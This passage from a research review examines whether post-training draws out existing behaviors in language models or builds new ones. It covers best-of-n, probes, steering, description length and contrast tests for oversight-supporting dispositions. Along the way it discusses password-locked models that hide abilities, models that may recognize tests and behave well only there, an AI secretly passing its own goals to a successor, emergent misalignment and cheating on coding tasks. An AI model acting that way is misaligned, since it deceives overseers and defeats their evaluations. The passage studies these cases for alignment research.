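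Another test, closer to the question of personas, gave the model about a hundred answers in the voice of a historical figure, such as Hitler. No answer was enough on its own to identify the speaker. The model then had to name the speaker and answer questions that depended on the name, such as who the speaker's doctor was. From two trillion tokens onward, OLMo3-32B got the name right about 90 percent of the time. But it didn't reliably use what it knew about the speaker to answer the further questions, where its accuracy varied between 20 and 95 percent from one checkpoint to the next.

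Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced these swings but didn't remove them. One additional training step hardly changed the results, so ordinary jitter between steps probably isn't the cause. Wen and colleagues suspect that general solutions compete with shallow ones for the network's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevail.

The differences can persist after further training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. In another comparison, the researchers gave two checkpoints the same general post-training, then attacked them by writing the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on their tests, scored 53 percent for robustness, and one taken at 4.9 trillion, which had done poorly, scored 21 percent.

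Developers should test the exact checkpoint they plan to train, using several sets of examples. One test can't establish how the model behaves in general, because a checkpoint's results on different datasets were often only weakly correlated.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection tests the scorer as well as the model. The model writes n replies, and the scorer keeps the one it rates highest. If people who did not help build the scorer agree that this reply shows the target behavior, then the model can produce the behavior and the scorer can recognize it, both of which feedback training requires.

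If the winning reply doesn't show the target behavior, someone should read the other replies. If any of them shows it, that points to a feedback failure. If none does, the problem is at least partly a repertoire failure at that sampling budget.

The method always returns a winner, even when every reply is bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) measured how often a scorer wrongly approved the winner. They had a 270-million-parameter Gemma model write movie reviews and counted only positive reviews as acceptable. As n rose from 1 to 32, the winners' average quality improved, but the number wrongly approved rose from 104 to 210 on 1,000 prompts.

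Suppose only 1 percent of replies are acceptable, and the scorer wrongly approves 5 percent of the rest. A batch of 32 replies has a little over a one-in-four chance of containing an acceptable one, but about an 80 percent chance of containing a bad one that the scorer approves. A larger batch is more likely to contain a rare behavior, but also more likely to contain something the scorer mistakes for it.

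### Why comparisons hide an absence

Preference data have a similar weakness, as the robot's walking speeds showed, because raters choose one reply from every pair even if both are bad. Asking raters how strongly they prefer a reply doesn't necessarily help. Lambert notes that some early projects did this but then reduced the answers to a binary signal for training.

Rho and Lee let the rater reject every reply. In their model, the chance of choosing reply i is

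P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the replies, Rᵢ is the quality of reply i relative to the rater's standard, and the 1 stands for rejecting them all. Suppose two good replies have values of 2 and 1, and two bad ones have values of −2 and −3. In an ordinary comparison, the better reply wins 73 percent of the time in both pairs. With the option to reject, the rater turns down the good pair 9 percent of the time and the bad pair 84 percent of the time.

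They recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the model often can't produce an acceptable reply, and improving the model with better demonstrations. They trained a scorer on such data and used a stricter threshold that rose with the number of samples. This reduced wrongly approved winners from 210 to 63, with little loss of average quality.

That experiment tested a filter for finished replies, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. Using rejections or absolute ratings to detect a missing behavior before feedback training is therefore still a proposal. Developers could try it with little extra work, because the rating guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences, already include a helpfulness score for each reply and a "Neither response is valid" option. Pairs with that label would have been the most useful for finding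 missing behaviors, but the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded them before training, according to Rho and Lee.

If raters reject both replies in a single pair, that is only weak evidence that the model can't produce an acceptable one. Even if 10 percent of a model's replies are acceptable, both replies in a random pair will be unacceptable 81 percent of the time. The rejection rate over many pairs is more informative. If replies are independent and raters are consistent, and raters reject both replies in a fraction r of pairs, then the fraction of acceptable replies is 1 − √r.

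Under the guidelines, raters should choose "neither" only for serious failures, such as ignoring the instructions, and should pick a winner if both replies are acceptable but could be better. A servile reply about retraining would easily pass that standard. To detect that a disposition is missing, raters would need a narrower question, such as whether either reply gives a reason beyond pleasing the user for supporting oversight.

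### The probability of a written demonstration

Developers can also write a reply that shows the target behavior and calculate the probability that the model would give it. This takes little computing because the model processes the text once instead of generating thousands of samples. Writing good demonstrations is the difficult part.

A high probability for one reply that shows a behavior is strong evidence that the model already has the behavior, because the behavior must be at least as common as that reply. If the model writes the reply once in 1,000 attempts, the behavior's rate is at least one in 1,000. A low probability is much weaker evidence that the behavior is rare. A 50-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has an overall probability of only about one in 56 million, even if the model makes the same point in other words every time.

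Jones and colleagues face this trade-off in their tests for dangerous chemical information. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence is efficient, but it may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions. Repeated sampling gives a better estimate of that frequency but takes much more computation.

Averaging over many demonstrations can also mislead. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with a source of good replies. They consider the share of those replies that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is. They prove that best-of-n selection succeeds with a number of samples proportional to N if and only if this share is small.

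Suppose model A makes each of ten equally common good replies 1,000 times less likely than the source does. Model B matches the source on nine of them but makes the tenth 10⁵⁰ times less likely. The average natural log of the shortfall is 6.9 for A and 11.5 for B, so B looks worse by this measure. Yet in 100 attempts, B will easily produce good replies, while A will usually produce none. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that this average could keep improving during training while coverage got worse.

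Coverage usually can't be calculated for demonstrations written by people, because nobody knows how likely the writers were to produce each one. A more practical test would pair each demonstration with a substitute of similar length and tone, such as a flatterer's answer to the same message. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the model before training gives the starting odds for the reweighting formula, though only for those exact wordings.

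### What probes find

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56 percent of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the sampled ones. For 9 percent of all questions, a probe trained to recognize correct answers ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples.

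One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three tests rated some of the candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
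| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge that answer, the model rated it highly but gave "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe ranked both correct answers first.

Better selection can't help when the correct answer never appears among the samples. Choosing each model's most likely token at every step gave an average accuracy of 21.2 percent, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7 percent. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32 percent.

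#### A representation that the answers did not use

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock tested whether models use the information they represent even when they only have to choose between two words. He tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. The models were given German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and had to classify each text as written by a person or an AI.

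Laubrock measured how well the probabilities of the two possible answers separated AI texts from human ones. In pairs of one AI text and one human text, this is the share in which the AI text gets the higher "AI" score, and chance is 50 percent. The typical probe ranked about 83 percent of chat pairs, 97 percent of newspaper pairs and almost all summary pairs correctly. The models' own answer probabilities often ranked pairs near chance and sometimes far below it. Those of the post-trained Qwen3 8B ranked only 24 percent of newspaper pairs correctly. A general preference for answering "human" can't explain this, because it would affect both texts in a pair.

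Post-training made the authorship answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B, for example, fell from 88 to 68 percent on the textbook summaries.

The effect was the opposite for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false ones perfectly in all six base models, yet the Apertus base model's answers ranked only about 27 percent of pairs correctly. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers ranked every pair correctly, and OLMo 2 improved from 71 to 99 percent. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, so post-training could not improve their accuracy on these statements.

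The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Because this is only a correlation, Laubrock also trained OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labeled authorship judgments about news articles. Training on the ordinary conversations alone had left the model near chance. With the added judgments, it ranked 94 percent of newspaper pairs and 84 percent of textbook pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the chat messages fell to 34 percent.

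The model had learned to use clues that worked for news but gave wrong answers for chats. Probes trained on the chats still separated the AI messages from the human ones about as well as before. Having a representation helped the model learn the new judgment quickly but didn't ensure that the judgment would carry over to a different kind of text.

A probe can also succeed without detecting the intended trait. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so the probes may have detected ordinary differences in style rather than a concept of AI authorship. A probe for respect for oversight could similarly detect politeness, especially if its training examples all came from conversations about retraining. A failed probe doesn't show that the trait is absent, because the model may represent it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

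### What steering adds

Laubrock also tried steering the models by pushing their activations along the direction that separated true from false negated statements, at the position where the model answers. This shifted the answers toward the truth in the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. In the base versions, it had no reliably greater effect than steering along control directions, although a probe could perfectly distinguish true from false statements at the same position.

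If steering works, the model can produce the behavior without a change to its weights. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* that some components of a model can push toward the preferred answer while others push against it. In some cases, changing one component reversed the outcome. They then trained small controllers, with between 256 and 16,384 parameters, to adjust activations at a few points. The models with controllers performed about as well as DPO-trained ones on three tasks, including summarization and answering from a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. The starting models could already produce the preferred behavior at times, so the result shows that steering can make a behavior reliable, not that it can uncover one that seemed to be missing.

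Importance sampling can estimate how rare a steered behavior is in ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues sample k replies from a steered model q and weight each success by how likely the ordinary model p is to write the same reply:

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. If half of the steered replies show the behavior, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the ordinary model than under the steered one, the estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of this size with about 500 samples, and their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

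The estimate will usually be too low if the steered model produces the behavior in only some of the ways it can occur. The method also requires examples of the behavior to build the steering vector, which developers may not have. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for examples by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model until the behavior becomes common, then reweighting its samples in the same way. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million that depended on particular tokens appearing, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

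Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method periodically shifts sampling toward unfinished replies that seem, based on the model's internal representations, more likely to lead to the rare event. Both approaches need a way to measure whether a reply is getting closer to the behavior. Such a measure is much easier to define when the behavior is using a particular word than when it is sincerely respecting oversight.

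### Tests for a disposition

Testing for a disposition requires many different situations. If a model behaves as intended in 30 situations chosen at random from those it will face, then by the same 3/n rule it could still fail in up to about 10 percent of all the situations it will face. Sampling its response to the retraining message 10,000 times wouldn't lower that figure, because that tests only one situation.

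The situations also have to separate the target behavior from its likely substitutes. Besides requests to hide a model's misconduct, testers could use demands for a change from someone with no authority, which a servile assistant might accept but a supporter of oversight should refuse. The judge has to tell these two characters apart, and developers can check this beforehand by having it rate replies that people have written in each voice. If the judge accepts the servile reply as the target, more sampling will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A model might also withhold a behavior it has.

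Testing situations in separate conversations may not show whether a model plays a consistent character. Suppose a model behaves as intended half of the time in each of two situations. It may play a consistent supporter of oversight in half of its conversations, or it may choose at random in each situation. If testers put both situations into one conversation, the model should pass both about 50 percent of the time in the first case and 25 percent in the second. Feedback could make the consistent supporter more common in the first case, but in the second there may be no such character to select.

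## How can training show whether a behavior was found or built?

Some evidence about whether a behavior was missing appears only once training begins. If the starting model already has the behavior, training only has to select it from the model's many behaviors, which should take little information. Building a new behavior should take much more. By comparison, 20 bits are enough to identify one book in a library of a million, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, but the text of a single novel takes roughly a million bits even after compression.

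### Counting the bits in a training run

Suppose Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model and training procedure. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, in which an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/4 takes two bits, and an answer with probability near 1 takes almost none. Alice and Bob then train their copies of the model on that answer, and Alice sends the next one using the updated predictions. The total number of bits for the whole list is the prequential (short for "predictive sequential") description length of the answers.

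This total includes bits that teach the model nothing general, because some answers remain uncertain however much it learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

excess description length = Σ −log₂ pᵢ − n · L

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th correct answer just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new answer.

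If two models start at chance on four-option questions, the first answer takes two bits to encode for either model. One model might already have the ability and only need to see what kind of answer the trainers want. Its second answer might then take one bit and every later answer 0.2 bits. The other model might have to learn the subject, so its first 600 answers might take two bits each, the next 400 an average of one bit each, and later ones 0.2 bits each.

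| Examples | Ability present: total bits | Ability present: excess | Ability absent: total bits | Ability absent: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 202.6 | 2.6 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 2,002.6 | 2.6 | 3,400 | 1,400 |

Both models end up equally good, but the one that already had the ability absorbed 2.6 bits and the other absorbed 1,400. The excess per example falls from the start in the model with the ability, while in the other it rises from zero to 1.4 bits at 1,000 examples and then falls to 0.14 at 10,000. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as the mark of elicitation and an early rise as the mark of teaching, their word for construction. The early part of the curve is needed to distinguish the two, because the excess is lower at 10,000 examples than at 1,000 in both models.

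### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain these patterns. If the answers are random, the expected excess is zero, because memorizing them doesn't help with new questions. The measure therefore excludes training effort that doesn't produce general improvement.

Eliciting a behavior can require only one example, because that example may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted.

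One yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. A yes then provides 10 bits of information and identifies the rule. On average, though, a yes-or-no answer can't carry more than one bit, and in this example it carries about 0.01 bits. Donoway and colleagues therefore go too far when they also write that the average information a label gives about the rule can equal the uncertainty over all the rules.

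Teaching produces a different pattern when a task has many parts and the model can't generalize until it has seen all of them. If 50 concepts come up at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see each at least once. The excess per example grows as the model nears full coverage, after which further examples become redundant.

Learning the answer format can obscure both patterns. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" and only then start learning the subject, so its excess per example drops before it rises. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Du and colleagues found early format gains in reinforcement learning, which suggests that this precaution matters.

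The most worrying toy model for dispositions concerns rare situations. A rule that saves Δ bits in a fraction π of cases improves the average by only π · Δ. If a model's attitude to correction matters in one conversation in a thousand, and learning the right attitude saves one bit each time, the average improves by 0.001 bits. Training could therefore change that attitude completely with almost no effect on the measure.

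Donoway and colleagues preview experiments from a companion paper in which Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models showed the predicted difference between elicitation and teaching. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one notation, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier teaching cut that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation between models.

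The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers to encode, but we can calculate an upper bound on the information its rewards convey. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits when 1 percent of attempts succeed. At that rate, the roughly 346,000 attempts during the 450-step plateau in the Manufactoria experiment could have supplied at most about 28,000 bits. That is little information for so much computing, but it may be enough to build a behavior.

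### How little information elicitation can take

Researchers can also limit how much information training adds to a model by training only a few of its parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training between a few thousand and tens of thousands closed 95 percent of the gap. If each parameter takes 16 bits, ten parameters hold at most 160 bits, which is far too little to store a new skill.

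*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. A model with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) scored 91 percent on grade-school math. The method worked less well on smaller models or without reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that such results cast doubt on what this kind of training teaches.

The size of the starting model matters in supervised training as well. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on only 29 reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek R1 gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct much of the available reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The 32-billion-parameter version also improved substantially when the researchers trained only 0.03 percent as many parameters, so its advantage didn't come simply from having more trainable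 parameters.

The smaller models got better at predicting unseen traces, even though their reasoning barely improved. Excess description length would count that improvement in prediction as learning. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish understanding from memorization or pattern matching.

None of these studies could establish what the starting model was able to do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover those abilities without the password. Training on one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. An ability that fine-tuning has just hidden may be easier to recover than one that pretraining left unused, so this result is closer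 to a best case than a typical one.

*Bits That Count* applies excess description length to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It finds that teaching a model a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information than eliciting an ability the model already has, for comparable performance. If a dangerous ability is latent, people with few resources may therefore be able to bring it out with a handful of examples.

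### Chess puzzles as a case of building

Chess may be a case where training built the behavior. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles acquired the skill from scratch. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, similarly reports that pretrained language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters could propose legal moves and solve chess problems after fine-tuning on between 1,000 and a million examples.

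If fine-tuning builds a skill, training fewer parameters should lower performance. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Its method turns analysis from Stockfish, a strong chess program, into explanations for training a language model. Full fine-tuning reached 40.9 percent on puzzles, while LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, reached between 32.1 and 38.8 percent. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that the model was learning new knowledge. But the best LoRA result was only 2.1 points below full fine-tuning, and poor tuning of LoRA could also produce a gap.

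Even a skill that training built from scratch can be a substitute for the one trainers wanted. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that can only do chess puzzles. It beat recent chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner puzzles, and the paper attributes this kind of success to pattern matching rather than a deeper understanding of the game. Trainers who wanted a model that understands chess could not tell from high puzzle scores whether they had one, even if they were sure that training had built the puzzle skill.

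### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of task complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs a task. This measures how small a change could be, regardless of how much the model actually absorbed in training. The length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program, so even a tiny program may have taken a very long search to find.

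Programs that store a prompt or training examples compress them with the model itself, so text the model already predicts well takes little space. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, stored examples among medium-length ones, and added weights among the longest.

The first gains take very short programs. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent on grade-school math. One of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Later gains take much longer programs. Raising the 32B model's math score from 72.2 to 78.4 percent took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many as the first gain.

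In SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, math performance kept improving until the adaptation reached about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. Adaptation this large would not ordinarily be called superficial. But the figure is only an upper bound and could be far too high. The math dataset takes about 30 million bits, so if the researchers produced the adapted weights by training on it, a program that stored the data and repeated the training could be over a thousand times shorter.

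The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore holds up well for the first large improvement on some tasks, which takes less than a kilobyte. It is much less convincing for the best scores. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on math and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on following instructions. None of the programs the researchers tried got the pretrained model to those higher scores.

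The sharp drop in program length after post-training could mean either that post-training made latent abilities easier to reach or that it built the abilities, because a short prompt can call up a new ability as easily as an old one. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know the program length for the model before post-training.

### When the amount of information misleads

A change that takes little information may have installed a substitute for the target behavior. In the earlier example with four characters, the supporter of oversight made up 0.1 percent of the starting mixture and the flatterer made up 30 percent. Picking out a character with share s takes log₂(1/s) bits, which is about 10 bits for the supporter and 1.7 for the flatterer. If the training examples fit both, the flatterer is the explanation that requires fewer bits. A very small amount of information is therefore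 good evidence that training found an existing behavior, but it doesn't show that this behavior is the target.

Small changes can also have broad effects. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalize surprisingly far beyond their training examples. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added one constant steering vector that pushed the model toward a general concept, which improved performance on the training task and in many other areas related to that concept. A constant push toward agreement would be a substitute for a behavior that should depend on the situation, such as accepting good corrections and declining bad ones.

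*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organization FAR.AI, proposes a related explanation for emergent misalignment. When an update has too little capacity to learn the task itself, the model may improve more easily by adopting a persona that fits the examples. If so, misalignment should be worst for adapters of intermediate size, since the smallest can't learn anything new and the largest can learn to write insecure code without changing the model's character.

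A model may need a lot of training to show an ability it already has if the training procedure is inefficient. Suppose the model that already has the ability trains at a very low learning rate, and the bits per answer fall steadily from 2 to 0.2 over 1,000 examples. The excess is then about 900 bits instead of 2.6, close to the 1,400 for the model that had to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the training procedure and recommend keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. Researchers could also run the same procedure on a password-locked model. If recovering an ability they know is there takes just as long, the procedure is probably inefficient.

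Sudden jumps in performance are also ambiguous. For example, a behavior might start at a frequency of one in a million, with enough samples for feedback to act on it, and each training step might multiply its odds by 1.1. It would stay below 1 percent for the first 96 steps, then climb from 10 to 90 percent between about steps 122 and 168. Training would only have amplified a rare behavior at a constant rate, but on an ordinary graph this would look like a discovery after a long period of failure.

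A graph of the log odds would show a straight line from the first step. To draw one, researchers would have to save copies of the model throughout the run and sample the early ones very heavily. The need for heavy sampling also limits pass@k comparisons before and after training. A bend in the line would suggest that something new had happened, though a change in the strength of the reward could also cause one.

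### Contrast tests

Neither the amount of information nor the shape of a learning curve identifies the behavior that training strengthened. For that, developers need situations in which the target and its substitutes lead to different responses. They can design such contrast tests in three steps:

1. List the substitutes that would have earned about the same feedback as the target.
2. For each substitute, find situations where it would respond differently from the target.
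3. Keep those situations out of training, and test the model on them afterwards.

Suppose developers want an assistant that accepts factual corrections on their merits. In training, a developer points out real mistakes, and the assistant earns a reward for accepting each correction. An assistant that agrees with whoever is present, or one that defers to anyone who claims to be in charge, would earn the same reward.

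| Situation | Judges corrections on their merits | Agrees with whoever is present | Defers to claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer points out a real mistake (as in training) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| An ordinary user points out a real mistake | Accepts | Accepts | Keeps its answer |
| An ordinary user "corrects" a right answer | Keeps its answer and explains why | Accepts | Keeps its answer |
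| Someone claiming to be a developer "corrects" a right answer | Keeps its answer and explains why | Accepts | Accepts |
| A developer has corrected a mistake and left, and a new user prefers the old answer | Keeps the correction | Returns to the old answer | Keeps the correction |

The first row can't distinguish between the three, no matter how many times the developers repeat it. The second detects deference to authority but not general agreeableness, and the third does the reverse. The fourth detects both, but an assistant that rejects every correction would also pass it. A good set of tests therefore includes both corrections the assistant should accept and ones it should reject.

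These tests depend on the developers knowing the right answer. A decision to retrain or switch off the assistant is different, because the assistant is meant to accept that decision from people entitled to make it, even when the assistant disagrees. Tests for that disposition should vary who gives the order and whether the assistant has good evidence of their authority.

A few contrast tests can outweigh a substitute's large initial advantage. Suppose an assistant that judges corrections on their merits passes 95 percent of the time, and one that agrees with whoever is present passes 5 percent of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds in favor of the intended assistant by 19. If the agreeable assistant is initially 65 times as likely, as the flatterer was after training in the earlier example, three passes in separate situations make the intended assistant about 105 times as likely. This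 calculation considers only two candidates. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them would also pass, so even many passes can't rule out a substitute nobody thought of.

If developers reward the right responses to all of their contrast situations, passing them no longer reveals much, because a model with a substitute behavior can learn those particular responses. Developers still need some of these situations in training, since feedback that never separates the target from a substitute can't favor the target. It makes sense to divide the situations by type and save whole types for testing. Testing on reworded training situations isn't enough. When Laubrock taught OLMo 2 to recognize AI-written news articles, the model also became good at recognizing AI-written textbook passages but did worse than chance on chat messages.

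Using a test repeatedly can also make it unreliable. If developers train 20 copies of a model and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass that way and be kept. Developers who use one set of tests to choose between training runs need another set for the final check.

Contrast situations, in which the target behavior and its substitutes lead to different responses, can also make the measurements of information more useful. Developers could fine-tune a disposable copy of the starting model on a few demonstrations from such situations, then test it on other types of contrast situation. If the copy passes after one or two demonstrations, the target was probably already available to the starting model, and an earlier result in favor of a substitute was more likely due to a failure of feedback or search than to a gap in the repertoire.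 If the copy needs thousands of demonstrations under a well-tuned procedure, or succeeds only in situations like those in its examples, the developers probably have to build the behavior.

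## Can a missing behavior be added before feedback begins?

If tests suggest that a starting model hardly ever shows the target behavior, developers can first try to add it by training the model on demonstrations of the behavior or on documents that describe it. Feedback can then select it. They should do this training before they freeze the reference model, because the KL penalty discourages large departures from that model.

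The earlier example with four characters shows how much this could help. There, feedback raised the supporter of oversight from 0.1 percent of the mixture to only 0.8 percent. Suppose developers raise its starting share to 10 percent, or use a stricter scorer that gives the flatterer and the servile assistant only 0.70 each, or do both:

| Change | Supporter's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
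| Stricter scorer | 5% |
| Higher starting share | 47% |
| Both | 85% |

The stricter scorer multiplies the supporter's odds by about six, whatever the supporter's starting share, so the supporter becomes the usual character only if it was already fairly common.

### Traits that are rare in human writing

Besides comfort with being switched off, Marks and colleagues list other traits that seldom appear in fiction: uncertainty about one's own nature, the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and comfort with having no lasting memory. Human authors have little or no experience of some of these situations. Many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are also bad role models. Marks and colleagues therefore favor adding stories and other descriptions of admirable AIs to pretraining or to midtraining, which is extra training on chosen documents before post-training.

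Anthropic's constitution for Claude is partly an attempt to supply such a role model. It describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. The preface to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names Claude as the document's primary audience. Marks and colleagues see the constitution as a new archetype for an AI assistant, which post-training then draws out.

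Training a model on a description of a behavior can change how it behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This is an easy case, since the model could presumably write German already and only had to connect it with a name. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* instead uses documents to teach a value, concern for animal welfare, which was chosen partly because ordinary training data don't focus on it.

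### Documents about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on the text about AI in its training data. If most of that text is about treacherous AIs, the model might learn to predict that it will be treacherous too, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs choosing well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them choosing badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

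The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly give it its own. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none to match the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
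|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2 versus 13.2 percent after post-training). Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

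These effects are large, but they don't show that documents can add a missing behavior. The aligned action was always one of the two options, so the models never had to generate it themselves, and the documents only changed how often they chose it. The ordinary base model also had only a weak preference to begin with, since choosing at random would give a rate of 50 percent.

The test questions also resembled the training documents. For each matched question, the training data included about 2,800 documents about similar scenarios. In the discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter guessed that this similarity explained much of the effect. The results on unmatched questions count against the simplest version of that objection, but those questions had the same format and also came from writing on AI safety. Tice and colleagues also found that the documents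 did not protect models against emergent misalignment, and they had the resources for only one run per condition.

### A test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and similar tasks.

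On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study and all three scored much higher than the models tested there. The effect mostly faded on seven chat tests, which covered topics including deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The copy trained on documents about good AIs did better on blackmail, but the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

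In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Results varied by test, but on average OpenAI detected no difference from the baseline with either kind of document.

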